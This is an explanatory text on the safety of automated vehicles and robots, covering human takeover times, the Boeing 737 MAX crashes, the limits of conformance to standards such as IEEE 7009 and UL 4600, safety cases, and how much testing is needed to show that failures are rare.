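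This assumption cannot apply to a Level 4 car, which has no driver. Shinde and colleagues propose instead to rate how reliably such a car can switch to its own fallback within the fault-tolerant time interval. They distinguish the rating a car is designed to achieve from the rating that tests support in a given setting. For example, a lorry with redundant steering may be designed to pull onto the hard shoulder, but it can only stop in its lane where roadworks block the shoulder. The proposal would make such gaps visible, though Shinde and colleagues do not yet report test results for a real vehicle.

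### Ten seconds to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with human fallbacks in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate, usually the hardest cases. Operators lose their skill when they rarely do the task by hand, and they get less practice as the automation improves. Even motivated people start to miss things after about half an hour of watching a screen on which almost nothing happens.

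UN Regulation 157 applies to Level 3 cars that keep their lane on motorways and similar roads. When the driver has to take over, the car issues a transition demand, which must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began, though it may start at once after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now permits, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. The car must also monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as blinking and head movements.

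Ten seconds appears to be enough for the average driver to take back control, but it may not be enough for the slowest. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take back control at 70 mph with no emergency ahead. The quickest needed about 2 seconds and the slowest almost 26. This range shows that a design based on the average driver would give some people too little time. The experiment does not show what share of drivers would miss a real deadline, because some participants would probably have hurried if they had seen danger.

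Drivers also take over less carefully when they are rushed. Christian Gold and colleagues gave inattentive drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds to avoid an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner, but they braked harder and checked their surroundings less. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed up to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over, so a driver with a hand on the wheel after three seconds may not yet be in full control.

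Drivers who are watching the road may still not take over when the automation fails. In test-track experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, drivers supervised a car that steered itself very reliably for about half an hour and then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it.

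### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed what can happen when a safety assessment relies on a wrong assumption about people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS acted when a sensor on the side of the nose indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

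On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain brought it back up each time. After he handed over control to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

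On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to give false readings just after take-off. Boeing had already told airlines to respond to such a failure by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. The crew did so, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

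Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds, in line with US Federal Aviation Administration guidance. On that basis, it rated the failure in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". If Boeing had rated it "catastrophic", the American rule on single failures would have prevented MCAS from depending on one sensor.

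Investigators found the assumption wrong in several ways. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A real failure also shook the control column and set off speed and altitude warnings, so the accident crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test and called the result catastrophic. Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about crews were consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect.

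The aircraft could have detected the failure at once by comparing its two sensors, which differed by 21 degrees. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to have a warning for such disagreements, but because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and switch itself off if they disagree. It also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle becomes too steep. Pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS, so switching it off is a fail-safe response that does not depend on how quickly they react.

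### Remote assistance and remote driving

Some driverless vehicles have a person in an office as a fallback. In remote driving, this person steers and brakes. In remote assistance, the person gives advice or permission while the vehicle keeps driving itself. The delivery robot's operator, who approves each crossing but does not steer, provides remote assistance.

If the video reaches a remote driver a quarter of a second late, a car at 15 metres per second is almost four metres further on than it appears. If the connection drops, the car has no driver. By contrast, a car with remote assistance can keep braking and avoiding obstacles while it waits for an answer, so a delay usually holds up the car and other traffic before it affects safety. Delays can still do harm when many cars wait at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

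Remote assistance is therefore poorly suited to emergencies. Cruise's staff, for example, connected too late to stop the car from pulling over. A remote assistant also sees the street only through the vehicle's own sensors. If mud on the delivery robot's lens hides a cyclist from the neural network, it may hide the cyclist from the assistant as well. This is a common-cause failure, and it makes human oversight a less independent check than it appears in a diagram of the system.

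### People who do rescue machines

Accident reports give a one-sided picture of human fallbacks because successful rescues often aren't investigated. The aircraft that crashed as Lion Air 610 had flown to Jakarta the evening before with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS had pushed its nose down on that flight too. With a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the electric trim motor and landed safely. But their fault report left out some of what happened, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

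Another crew overcame a similar failure in October 2008. A Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three data units sent false readings of the plane's angle to the oncoming air, and the flight computers twice pitched the nose down. The pilots regained control within seconds each time and landed at the nearest suitable airport. All 315 people aboard survived, though more than 100 were injured. The pilots had more height in which to recover than the two 737 crews, who had only just taken off.

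In 2019 Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA tried to count such rescues. They used an estimate that pilots deal with an equipment malfunction on about one normal flight in five, and calculated that pilots had handled malfunctions on roughly 157,000 flights for every accident involving human error. Most of those malfunctions would not have caused a crash even if nobody had acted, so the figure greatly overstates how many crashes pilots prevented. It still counters the impression that people mainly add errors to machines that would otherwise work.

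Test drivers have a similar record on the road. In 2020 Waymo published an analysis of 6.1 million miles in Arizona, mostly with trained drivers ready to take over. Its cars were in 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not intervened, and found another 29. If Waymo's simulations are roughly right, the drivers prevented more contacts than occurred.

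These rescuers were professionals whose job was to watch the machine. Airline pilots also practise handling failures in simulators and work in pairs. The owner of a Level 3 car has none of this preparation and may be watching a film when the car signals them to take over.

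## Why conformance does not establish safety

A developer that follows IEEE 7009 can declare that its robot conforms to a standard for fail-safe design. The bodies that publish such standards do not promise that a conforming robot is safe, though a town council might take the declaration to mean that it is.

Every IEEE standard includes or refers to a notice in which IEEE (2019) states that its standards "do not guarantee or ensure safety" and that it does not verify the accuracy of their content. IEEE leaves users to work out which safety practices are appropriate. IEEE working groups may not change the notice's wording.

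The notice limits IEEE's legal liability, so it is weak evidence about the quality of any particular standard. The advice that IEEE's standards arm gives drafters in its style manual is more informative (IEEE SA, 2021). Drafters should replace phrases such as "to ensure safety" with "to improve safety". They should call a practice "safe" only if tests have shown it to be safe in all cases, which is typically not the case according to the manual. They may call it "safer" if they can demonstrate that it is. The title of IEEE 7009 nevertheless contains "fail-safe", which fits this advice only if readers know the term's technical meaning.

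According to The Robot Report, a trade news site, UL, the American organisation behind UL 4600, also cautioned when it published the first edition in 2020 that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle", though it said that conformance promotes more rigorous engineering. The scope section of the third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes the requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

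### Six conditions

People often argue that software is fit for safety-critical use because it conforms to a standard, as the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway note in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015). For that inference to work, six things must be true:

1. The requirements cover every hazard that matters, and are strict enough to make the risk acceptable.
2. The assumptions behind the requirements hold in use.
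3. The developer's evidence is sound.
4. The assessor judges the evidence correctly.
5. The system and its surroundings stay as they were when the assessor examined them.
6. Systems that each conform are also safe together.

If any of these six conditions is false, the machine may still be safe, but its conformance no longer shows that it is. Even if each condition had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only about a 74% chance that all six were true.

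### Hazards that the requirements leave out

Under ISO 26262, developers rate and treat hazards one by one. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard does not explicitly require developers to add up the total risk or examine how unrelated hazards affect each other. Small risks add up in a car, as they do across an airliner's failure conditions, so a developer could judge each risk acceptable without noticing that the total is unacceptable.

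Some hazards fall outside the definitions. A standard concerned with injuries caused by malfunctions barely addresses a car that stops as designed in front of a fire engine. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. Often the car had stopped, rather than moved dangerously, because it could not handle the situation. Koopman and Widen say nobody definitively showed that these incidents harmed anyone, though they delayed and distracted crews.

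ISO 21448 asks developers to search for unknown hazards, but it presumes they can find enough of them before release. This may be impossible if most of the danger comes from a very large number of rare events. Suppose a robotaxi can meet 10,000 kinds of hazard, each once in 100 million miles. Together they occur about once every 10,000 miles. In 10 million miles of driving, the developer would meet only about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. Even if it dealt with all of those, the rest together would still occur about once every 11,000 miles.

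Many software standards are also mainly about correctness, meaning whether software meets its specification. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, leaves safety analysis to other documents, and its users check the code against requirements that someone else has derived. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX did what its designers had specified, but the specification was flawed. In an example from Graydon and Holloway, ISO 26262 applies to a car's electronic stability control system if the manufacturer fits one, but the decision whether to fit one may affect safety more than how well the engineers build it.

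Safety standards have also traditionally excluded deliberate attacks. Graydon and Holloway describe a car radio that turns itself up at higher speeds. It needs a data link to the engine's controller, and an attacker might use that link to reach the brakes. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep over the internet through its entertainment system, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

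### Assumptions that fail in use

American regulators investigated a series of collisions between emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. Koopman and Widen report at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. Autopilot's design assumed that drivers would pay attention and use it only on suitable roads, but the car did too little to enforce either condition. This shortcoming, rather than a single reproducible defect, led to the eventual recall.

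Other assumptions are so ordinary that nobody writes them down. Robotaxis in San Francisco have driven through the yellow tape around an emergency scene and dragged it down the street, along with fallen power lines. The tape is a harmless strip of plastic, but people know it means "keep out". A developer may never have recorded that the car must not cross it.

### Unsound evidence and mistaken assessors

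Test results can be falsified. In 2023 an independent committee found that the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu had cheated in safety tests for decades, with 174 irregularities across 64 models. In some crash tests, engineers set off the airbags with a timer because the control unit that should have triggered them was not ready. Later tests indicated that most of the models did meet the requirements, but until then their certificates had been no evidence of it.

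An assessor may also miss such things. The German certification firm TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, for more than ten years without discovering that PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP usually knew when the auditors were coming, and its staff hid the evidence.

Honest assessors can also disagree about whether a system complies. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, proposed that assessors should be able to determine compliance objectively. That is easier with a rule such as "test every line of code" than with a goal such as "show that the risk is acceptable". Some engineers therefore claim that goal-based standards demand more competent regulators. Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, sketched experiments to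 test this claim.

### Systems that change after the assessment

In October 2021 Tesla sent a new version of its driver-assistance software to several thousand cars. A communication fault between two computer chips made some cars give false collision warnings or brake without reason. Tesla withdrew the update within about a day and later recalled 11,704 cars. The update had not changed the cars' brakes or sensors, but an assessment made the week before would no longer have described how the cars behaved.

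A single software update can change two million vehicles overnight, according to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026). A manufacturer can therefore quickly correct a dangerous fault in all of them, as Tesla did, or introduce one.

Surroundings change too, as when a town puts cycle lanes on the pavements where a delivery robot works. The standard also ages. IEEE reviews each of its standards at least every ten years and warns that one unrevised for longer than that does not wholly reflect the state of the art.

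### Safe alone, unsafe together

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Each had a working collision-avoidance system, and the two systems coordinated to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. But an air traffic controller, unaware of this, had just told the first crew to descend. That crew followed the controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Investigators found that the international rules on whether crews should follow the controller or the system were incomplete and partly contradictory.

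Li and colleagues studied this kind of problem mathematically. In their model, a regulator publishes one or more reference machines, called the seed, and each developer tests its own machine against the seed without seeing other developers' designs. Machines that are safe with the seed may still be unsafe with each other, so the regulator cannot ensure safety by approving every machine that passes.

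The simplest illustration uses points on a sheet of paper. Two points are "safe" together if they are at most a distance *δ* apart. The regulator publishes one point. One developer then places a point *δ* to its left, and another places one *δ* to its right. Each new point is safe with the regulator's point, but the two new points are 2*δ* apart and so unsafe with each other.

The same thing can happen with cars. Li and colleagues model a line of cars travelling at the same speed *v* with the same gap *g* between them. The car in front brakes hard, and the next starts braking after a reaction time *t*. If the follower brakes less hard than the leader, it avoids a collision only when

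*v·t* + *v*²/2*a*(follower) ≤ *g* + *v*²/2*a*(leader)

where *a* is each car's braking rate. Suppose the cars travel at 20 metres per second, 26 metres apart, and all react in half a second. The regulator's reference car brakes at 5 m/s². Developer A's car brakes at 4 m/s² and developer B's at 8 m/s².

| Follower | Leader | Distance the follower needs | Distance available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
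| Car A | Reference car | 60 m | 66 m | Stops in time |
| Reference car | Car B | 50 m | 51 m | Stops in time |
| Car A | Car B | 60 m | 51 m | Hits car B at about 8.5 m/s |

Cars A and B are both safe with the reference car, whichever is in front, and each is safe with copies of itself. But A crashes when it follows B.

Li and colleagues derive a stricter test that prevents this. A car passes if it brakes no harder than the hardest-braking reference car and needs no more distance to stop than the reference car with the longest stopping distance. It may need more distance if it could still stop behind the hardest-braking car that can exist. With the single reference car above, both A and B fail, A because it needs too much distance to stop and B because it brakes too hard. An engineer looking at car B alone would probably consider its strong brakes a safety feature.

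If the regulator adds car B to the seed, B's braking becomes acceptable and other cars like it can pass. Car A then fails even the basic test, because it can't safely follow B. Li and colleagues prove that adding machines to the seed never reduces the number of designs that are certain to be safe together, since the regulator has committed everyone to a more specific convention.

Conventions were the main problem in the second example, a simulated warehouse. The robots differ only in which of the eight neighbouring squares in front of them they watch before giving way, so there are 256 possible designs. Only 38 of these designs work with copies of themselves, and at most five different designs can all work together. Some robots give way to the left and others to the right, and the two types cannot avoid colliding.

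These models are much simpler than a real street. Regulators could not yet apply the stricter test, because there is usually no formula for it for complex machines and how to choose a good seed remains an open question. But one counterexample is enough to show that conformance does not establish safety. The braking cars are one, and more realistic machines have more ways to conflict.

Existing standards offer little protection against this. IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the minimum assumptions an automated vehicle's safety model must make about how other road users may reasonably be expected to move. Li and colleagues call it a step toward covering interaction, but report that it sets no assessment procedure and does not prescribe how the vehicle itself should behave. It also does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe with each other.

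### Do standards reduce accidents?

A standard that occasionally fails all six conditions could still prevent many accidents. Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop in May 2014 on whether standards for safety-critical software do this, and concluded that little is known about whether these standards work, or even what "work" means. Without this knowledge, people who rely on a standard are taking part in an experiment, which is unplanned if nobody collects the right data.

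The participants proposed several meanings, each with a difficulty of its own.

| What "the standard works" could mean | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| It limits the uncertainty about whether a system is safe | Too little is known to say whether any standard does this |
| It makes certain known mistakes rarer | New kinds of system may fail in new ways |
| It makes developers more competent or keeps incompetent ones out | The best teams might build safe software without it |
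| It gives certifiers the power to insist on safer designs | The benefit depends on the certifiers' judgement |

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that researchers cannot evaluate a standard by measuring failures, because nobody expects good safety-critical software to fail in operation at all. They propose testing the theory behind certification instead. Companies are also reluctant to release their records, and results from experiments with students may not generalize to professional engineers. Testing each required technique separately would be easier, but it could miss techniques that work only in combination with others.

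The evidence for other kinds of standard is better. In 2015 Charles Kahane of the US road safety regulator estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half through seat belts. Most of these technologies are linked to federal standards, but manufacturers had fitted some before any standard required it, so the estimate shows the value of the equipment more clearly than that of the rules. It also covers features whose effect can be seen in thousands of crashes a year, unlike that of a fallback that operates once in a machine's life.

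Enforcement seems to matter too. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared Californian workplaces randomly chosen for safety inspections with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more in the inspected workplaces. This supports the idea that a standard works partly by giving inspectors leverage.

A 2024 study by Kala Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel examined OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing workplace safety. The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others, and after certification they had about a fifth fewer than expected without it. Someone who simply compared certified and uncertified workplaces would have attributed both differences to the standard. The study suggests that a process standard can reduce injuries, but these injuries are common enough to count and managers can learn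 from each one, which isn't true of a failure that might occur once in the life of a fleet.

### The record of aviation software

Defenders of standards can reply that standards record lessons from past accidents. After the Überlingen collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow their collision-avoidance equipment even when a controller contradicts it. No airline has to learn this from its own accident. Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, described it as requirements and "safety lessons learned" in a press release by Underwriters Laboratories (2020). Even if nobody can measure the effect of a whole standard, ignoring these lessons would be foolish.

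Most of the support for this reply comes from aviation. Engineers have built airliner software to DO-178C and its predecessors since the 1980s, and that software has an excellent safety record. Graydon and Holloway quote a researcher who credits standards with "dramatically" lowering accident rates in industries such as aviation.

Graydon and Holloway are not convinced that a correlation between conformance and safety shows that the standard works. Careful developers may produce both good paperwork and safe software, so the standard need not be the cause of the safety. Several workshop participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without their standards. Nobody has measured the correlation properly either. The standards have changed over the years, and some assessors reportedly interpret them more loosely than others.

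In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply after take-off from Perth because a software error let it use data from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and landed safely. The flight counts as a success in accident statistics, although its safety depended partly on the pilots.

The record shows that aviation's standards, regulators, trained crews and accident investigators can together produce complex software that very rarely kills anyone. It would be reckless to abandon DO-178C merely because nobody has isolated its contribution. But the record can't show that a delivery robot would be equally safe if its developer followed a similar standard without comparable regulators, trained operators and accident investigators. Graydon and Holloway add that a standard may work less well for new systems with more complex functions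 or more autonomy than for past systems.

The lessons built into a standard can also be the wrong ones for a new machine. DO-178C's levels of rigour depend on how a software failure would affect the aircraft and its occupants. A drone has no occupants, and losing the drone may matter much less than a collision with an airliner.

### Safety cases

One remedy is the safety case in UL 4600, which requires the developer to argue directly that its system is safe instead of relying on a checklist. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that it crosses roads with acceptable risk. This depends on smaller claims, for example that the operator's video arrives in time and that the robot can reach the pavement after a power failure. Once the developer writes down the claim about power failure, someone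 may notice that a loose battery cable would make it false.

A safety case can address most of the six conditions explicitly. UL 4600 lists many topics that developers must consider, and they must add any others relevant to their system. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test the safety case's argument after release. If the robot's safety case assumes one breakdown in 100,000 crossings and the fleet has one in 10,000, the developer knows that this assumption is wrong.

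UL states on its website that its standard sets neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor an acceptable level of risk. The developer chooses the level and argues for it. Two robots could therefore both conform even if one poses ten times the risk of the other. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the developer audits its own work and then needs an independent assessment, but the assessor may be one of the developer's own employees.

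UL Standards & Engagement reports in *Autonomous Vehicles* that some companies have used UL 4600 to build their safety cases. A proposed American law, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of autonomous lorries to produce a safety case. The lorries would have to be at least as safe as those without automation. UL Standards & Engagement recommends UL 4600 as a way to meet this requirement, but it has an interest in the matter because it now publishes the standard.

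#### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology firm QinetiQ as independent adviser.

The Nimrod Review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the British government, concluded that escaping fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct beside a fuel tank. Changes to the original design, including the in-flight refuelling equipment, contributed to the danger. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have identified this fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

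The Nimrod safety case had become a paper exercise. The people who wrote it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified without making this clear to the ministry, and QinetiQ gave its approval without checking the work properly. A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, but no one reopened the safety case in response.

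A safety case is dangerous because the people writing it begin with the conclusion. They have to show that the system is safe, so they look for support and stop when they have enough. A prescriptive standard at least requires some checks that the developer would not have chosen. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter and written by the people who operate the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger.

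The Nimrod's safety case is not fully representative because engineers wrote it for an old aircraft whose design they could no longer easily change. A robot's developer can write the argument during design, when problems are easier to fix, and the performance indicators in UL 4600 give the developer a reason to revisit it later. But indicators help only if somebody responds to them, and the Nimrod's burst duct was a clear warning that nobody acted on adequately. A safety case gives a competent and sceptical assessor much more to examine than a checklist does, but a careless assessor can still sign it without scrutinising the argument.

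### Safety as a set of constraints

Even a careful safety case can show only that a system is safe by the definition of "safe" it uses. Many companies that develop automated vehicles rely on a positive risk balance, meaning that the vehicles cause less harm in total than human drivers. Koopman and Widen consider this too narrow, and give the example of a system that halves road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, such a system would reduce the total to 50 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40.

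Koopman and Widen propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, as shown by a safety case. A limit on total risk would normally be one of them. Others could limit the risk to particular groups or forbid certain behaviour whatever its effect on the total. In symbols, if *R* is the total risk and *R*ᵢ the risk to group *i*, the system must satisfy

*R* ≤ *L*, and *R*ᵢ ≤ *L*ᵢ for every group *i*, and every rule of behaviour

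where *L* and *L*ᵢ are the limits. In the imagined city, a limit of 20 pedestrian deaths a year would rule the system out although it saves 50 lives.

The rules of behaviour cover cases that developers would struggle to express as a probability of injury. Koopman and Widen say, for example, that a robotaxi should leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if its software calculates no risk of a collision. It should also avoid a street where an earlier robotaxi has become stuck. In a third example, Tesla programmed cars to break the law by rolling through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which the road safety regulator treated as a safety defect. Koopman and Widen argue that people would reject such behaviour even if a study found that it reduced accidents overall.

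Koopman and Widen also change the definition of a safety case. The usual definition, which UL 4600 takes from a British defence standard, requires a "valid" case that a system is safe "in a given environment". Theirs requires a "sound" argument. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. The Nimrod's safety case rested on a false premise. Their definition also drops the limit to a given environment, so the developer must show what the machine does outside that environment too.

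A serious utilitarian objection is that 50 more people die each year if the limit on pedestrian deaths keeps the system off the road. Koopman and Widen reply that the people affected would not accept the result just because total deaths had fallen. That is probably true, but it does not settle whether they would be right to reject it. The constraints do at least show how pedestrians are weighed against passengers. A developer that reports only total deaths has also made that choice without disclosing it.

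Adding constraints also creates more work for the developer and more chances to leave one out. Koopman and Widen concede that designers can't foresee every constraint, since some will depend on future court decisions. They therefore want safety engineering to continue throughout a system's life and describe their definitions as the start of a discussion.

Koopman and Widen doubt that reading the old definitions generously would achieve the same result, because a company that cares mainly about compliance will choose the reading that costs least to meet. Suppose the delivery robots often halt on narrow pavements and force wheelchair users into the road. No part has malfunctioned, most halts injure nobody, and the total risk may be lower than that of the vans the robots replaced. The company could leave these halts out of its safety case under the old definitions, but it would have to deal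 with them under the new ones, because a pattern of harm to one group counts as a risk.

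## What testing and operating records can show

A standard could avoid arguments about hazards and evidence by setting a maximum rate of dangerous failures, but when failures are rare, showing that a system meets the limit takes a long time. The standard might require that a delivery robot fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours, and leave the developer to prove it by running robots and counting failures. A failure would count whatever its cause, so nobody would have to list the hazards in advance.

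### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has a probability *p* of failing in each hour, independently of every other hour. Its chance of running for *n* hours without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*pn*)

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no worse than *p*, an assessor needs a clean run so long that a machine failing at rate *p* would complete it only 5% of the time. Setting exp(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives

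*n* = ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*

To demonstrate a rate of one failure in a million hours, the robots must therefore run for 3 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 50, each working ten hours a day, would need more than 16 years. To demonstrate a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, the same fleet would need about 20 months, which is feasible for a patient developer.

The rule assumes that no failures occur during the test. If one occurs, the required test time rises to about 4.7/*p* hours, and after two it rises to 6.3/*p*. A machine that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail at least once during the test. Even a machine twice as good as required has only a 22% chance of completing 3/*p* hours without a failure, and one ten times as good has a 74% chance.

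Demonstrating that a system meets aviation's "extremely improbable" target of one failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need more than three centuries.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. The American road death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph would cover in about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires roughly 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

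### What the rule takes for granted

The formula treats each hour as an independent trial, but machines in a fleet share software, maps and networks. In early April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). An hour of driving by each of a hundred cars on an ordinary day gives almost no information about a failure that stops all of them at once.

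The system must also stay the same. If the robots' developer updates their software every month, the fleet of 50 runs for only about 15,000 hours between updates. Under a strict reading, a month without failures supports a claim of no more than one failure in 5,000 hours, and the count restarts with the next update. Most updates change little, so discarding all the earlier evidence is excessive, but someone has to justify keeping it. The developer also cannot avoid the problem by starting from a neural network that somebody else has validated, because, as Ullrich and colleagues note, further training makes the earlier evidence obsolete.

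Finally, the test must resemble real use. A robot that fails only on wet leaves could run cleanly for millions of summer hours.

### The two 1993 papers

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examined the main ways software developers had hoped to avoid such long testing. One was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers find and fix bugs. The paper found that this also needs far too much testing when the target failure rate is extremely low. Another was to multiply the failure rates of separately written programs, which assumes that the programs fail independently. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's had already cast doubt on that assumption, and showing independence at the required level would take as long as testing the whole system.

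Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour trip without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours. No feasible test could convince an assessor that the program fails only once per billion hours unless the assessor almost believed it already. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, including mathematical proofs and a careful development process, and found none of it strong enough to justify belief in such a low failure rate.

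Both papers conclude that nobody can know from testing, before software enters service, whether it is that reliable, so no developer could meet a standard that required such proof. Some software may be that reliable, and neither paper shows otherwise.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Assessors have evidence about a system before they test it, including design reviews, analyses and the history of similar products. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience can make the system look more reliable than the evidence supports.

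Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini, Peter Bishop and others developed, asks for less. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than *ε*". The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. For a clean test, that means the rate is exactly *ε* if the assessor is right and just above the target *p* if the assessor is wrong. A rate just above *p* is bad enough to break the claim but the least likely to have shown itself. If *θ* is the assessor's initial confidence, the odds that the machine meets the target after *n* clean hours are at least

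*θ*/(1 − *θ*) · exp((*p* − *ε*)·*n*)

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The table shows the test needed to reach that confidence when the assessor initially believes the machine is at least ten times better than the target.

| Initial confidence | Clean hours needed | For one failure in a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3/*p* | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7/*p* | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8/*p* | 830,000 |

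Good earlier evidence can thus cut the test to less than a third of the usual length. This is valuable for the delivery robot, but demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would still take about 95,000 years. The result is also unreliable if the initial confidence is unjustified. The engineers who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe, and would presumably have entered a high figure for their initial confidence.

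Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini later used similar mathematics to study gradual deployment, in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. A developer starts with a few vehicles and uses their clean record to justify a somewhat larger fleet. Modest confidence is enough at first because the few vehicles will not drive far. Robotaxi companies have done something close to this, though the early passengers and the people around the cars carry the risk while the evidence accumulates.

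### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It publishes comparisons between its crashes and those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences in those comparisons.

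| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

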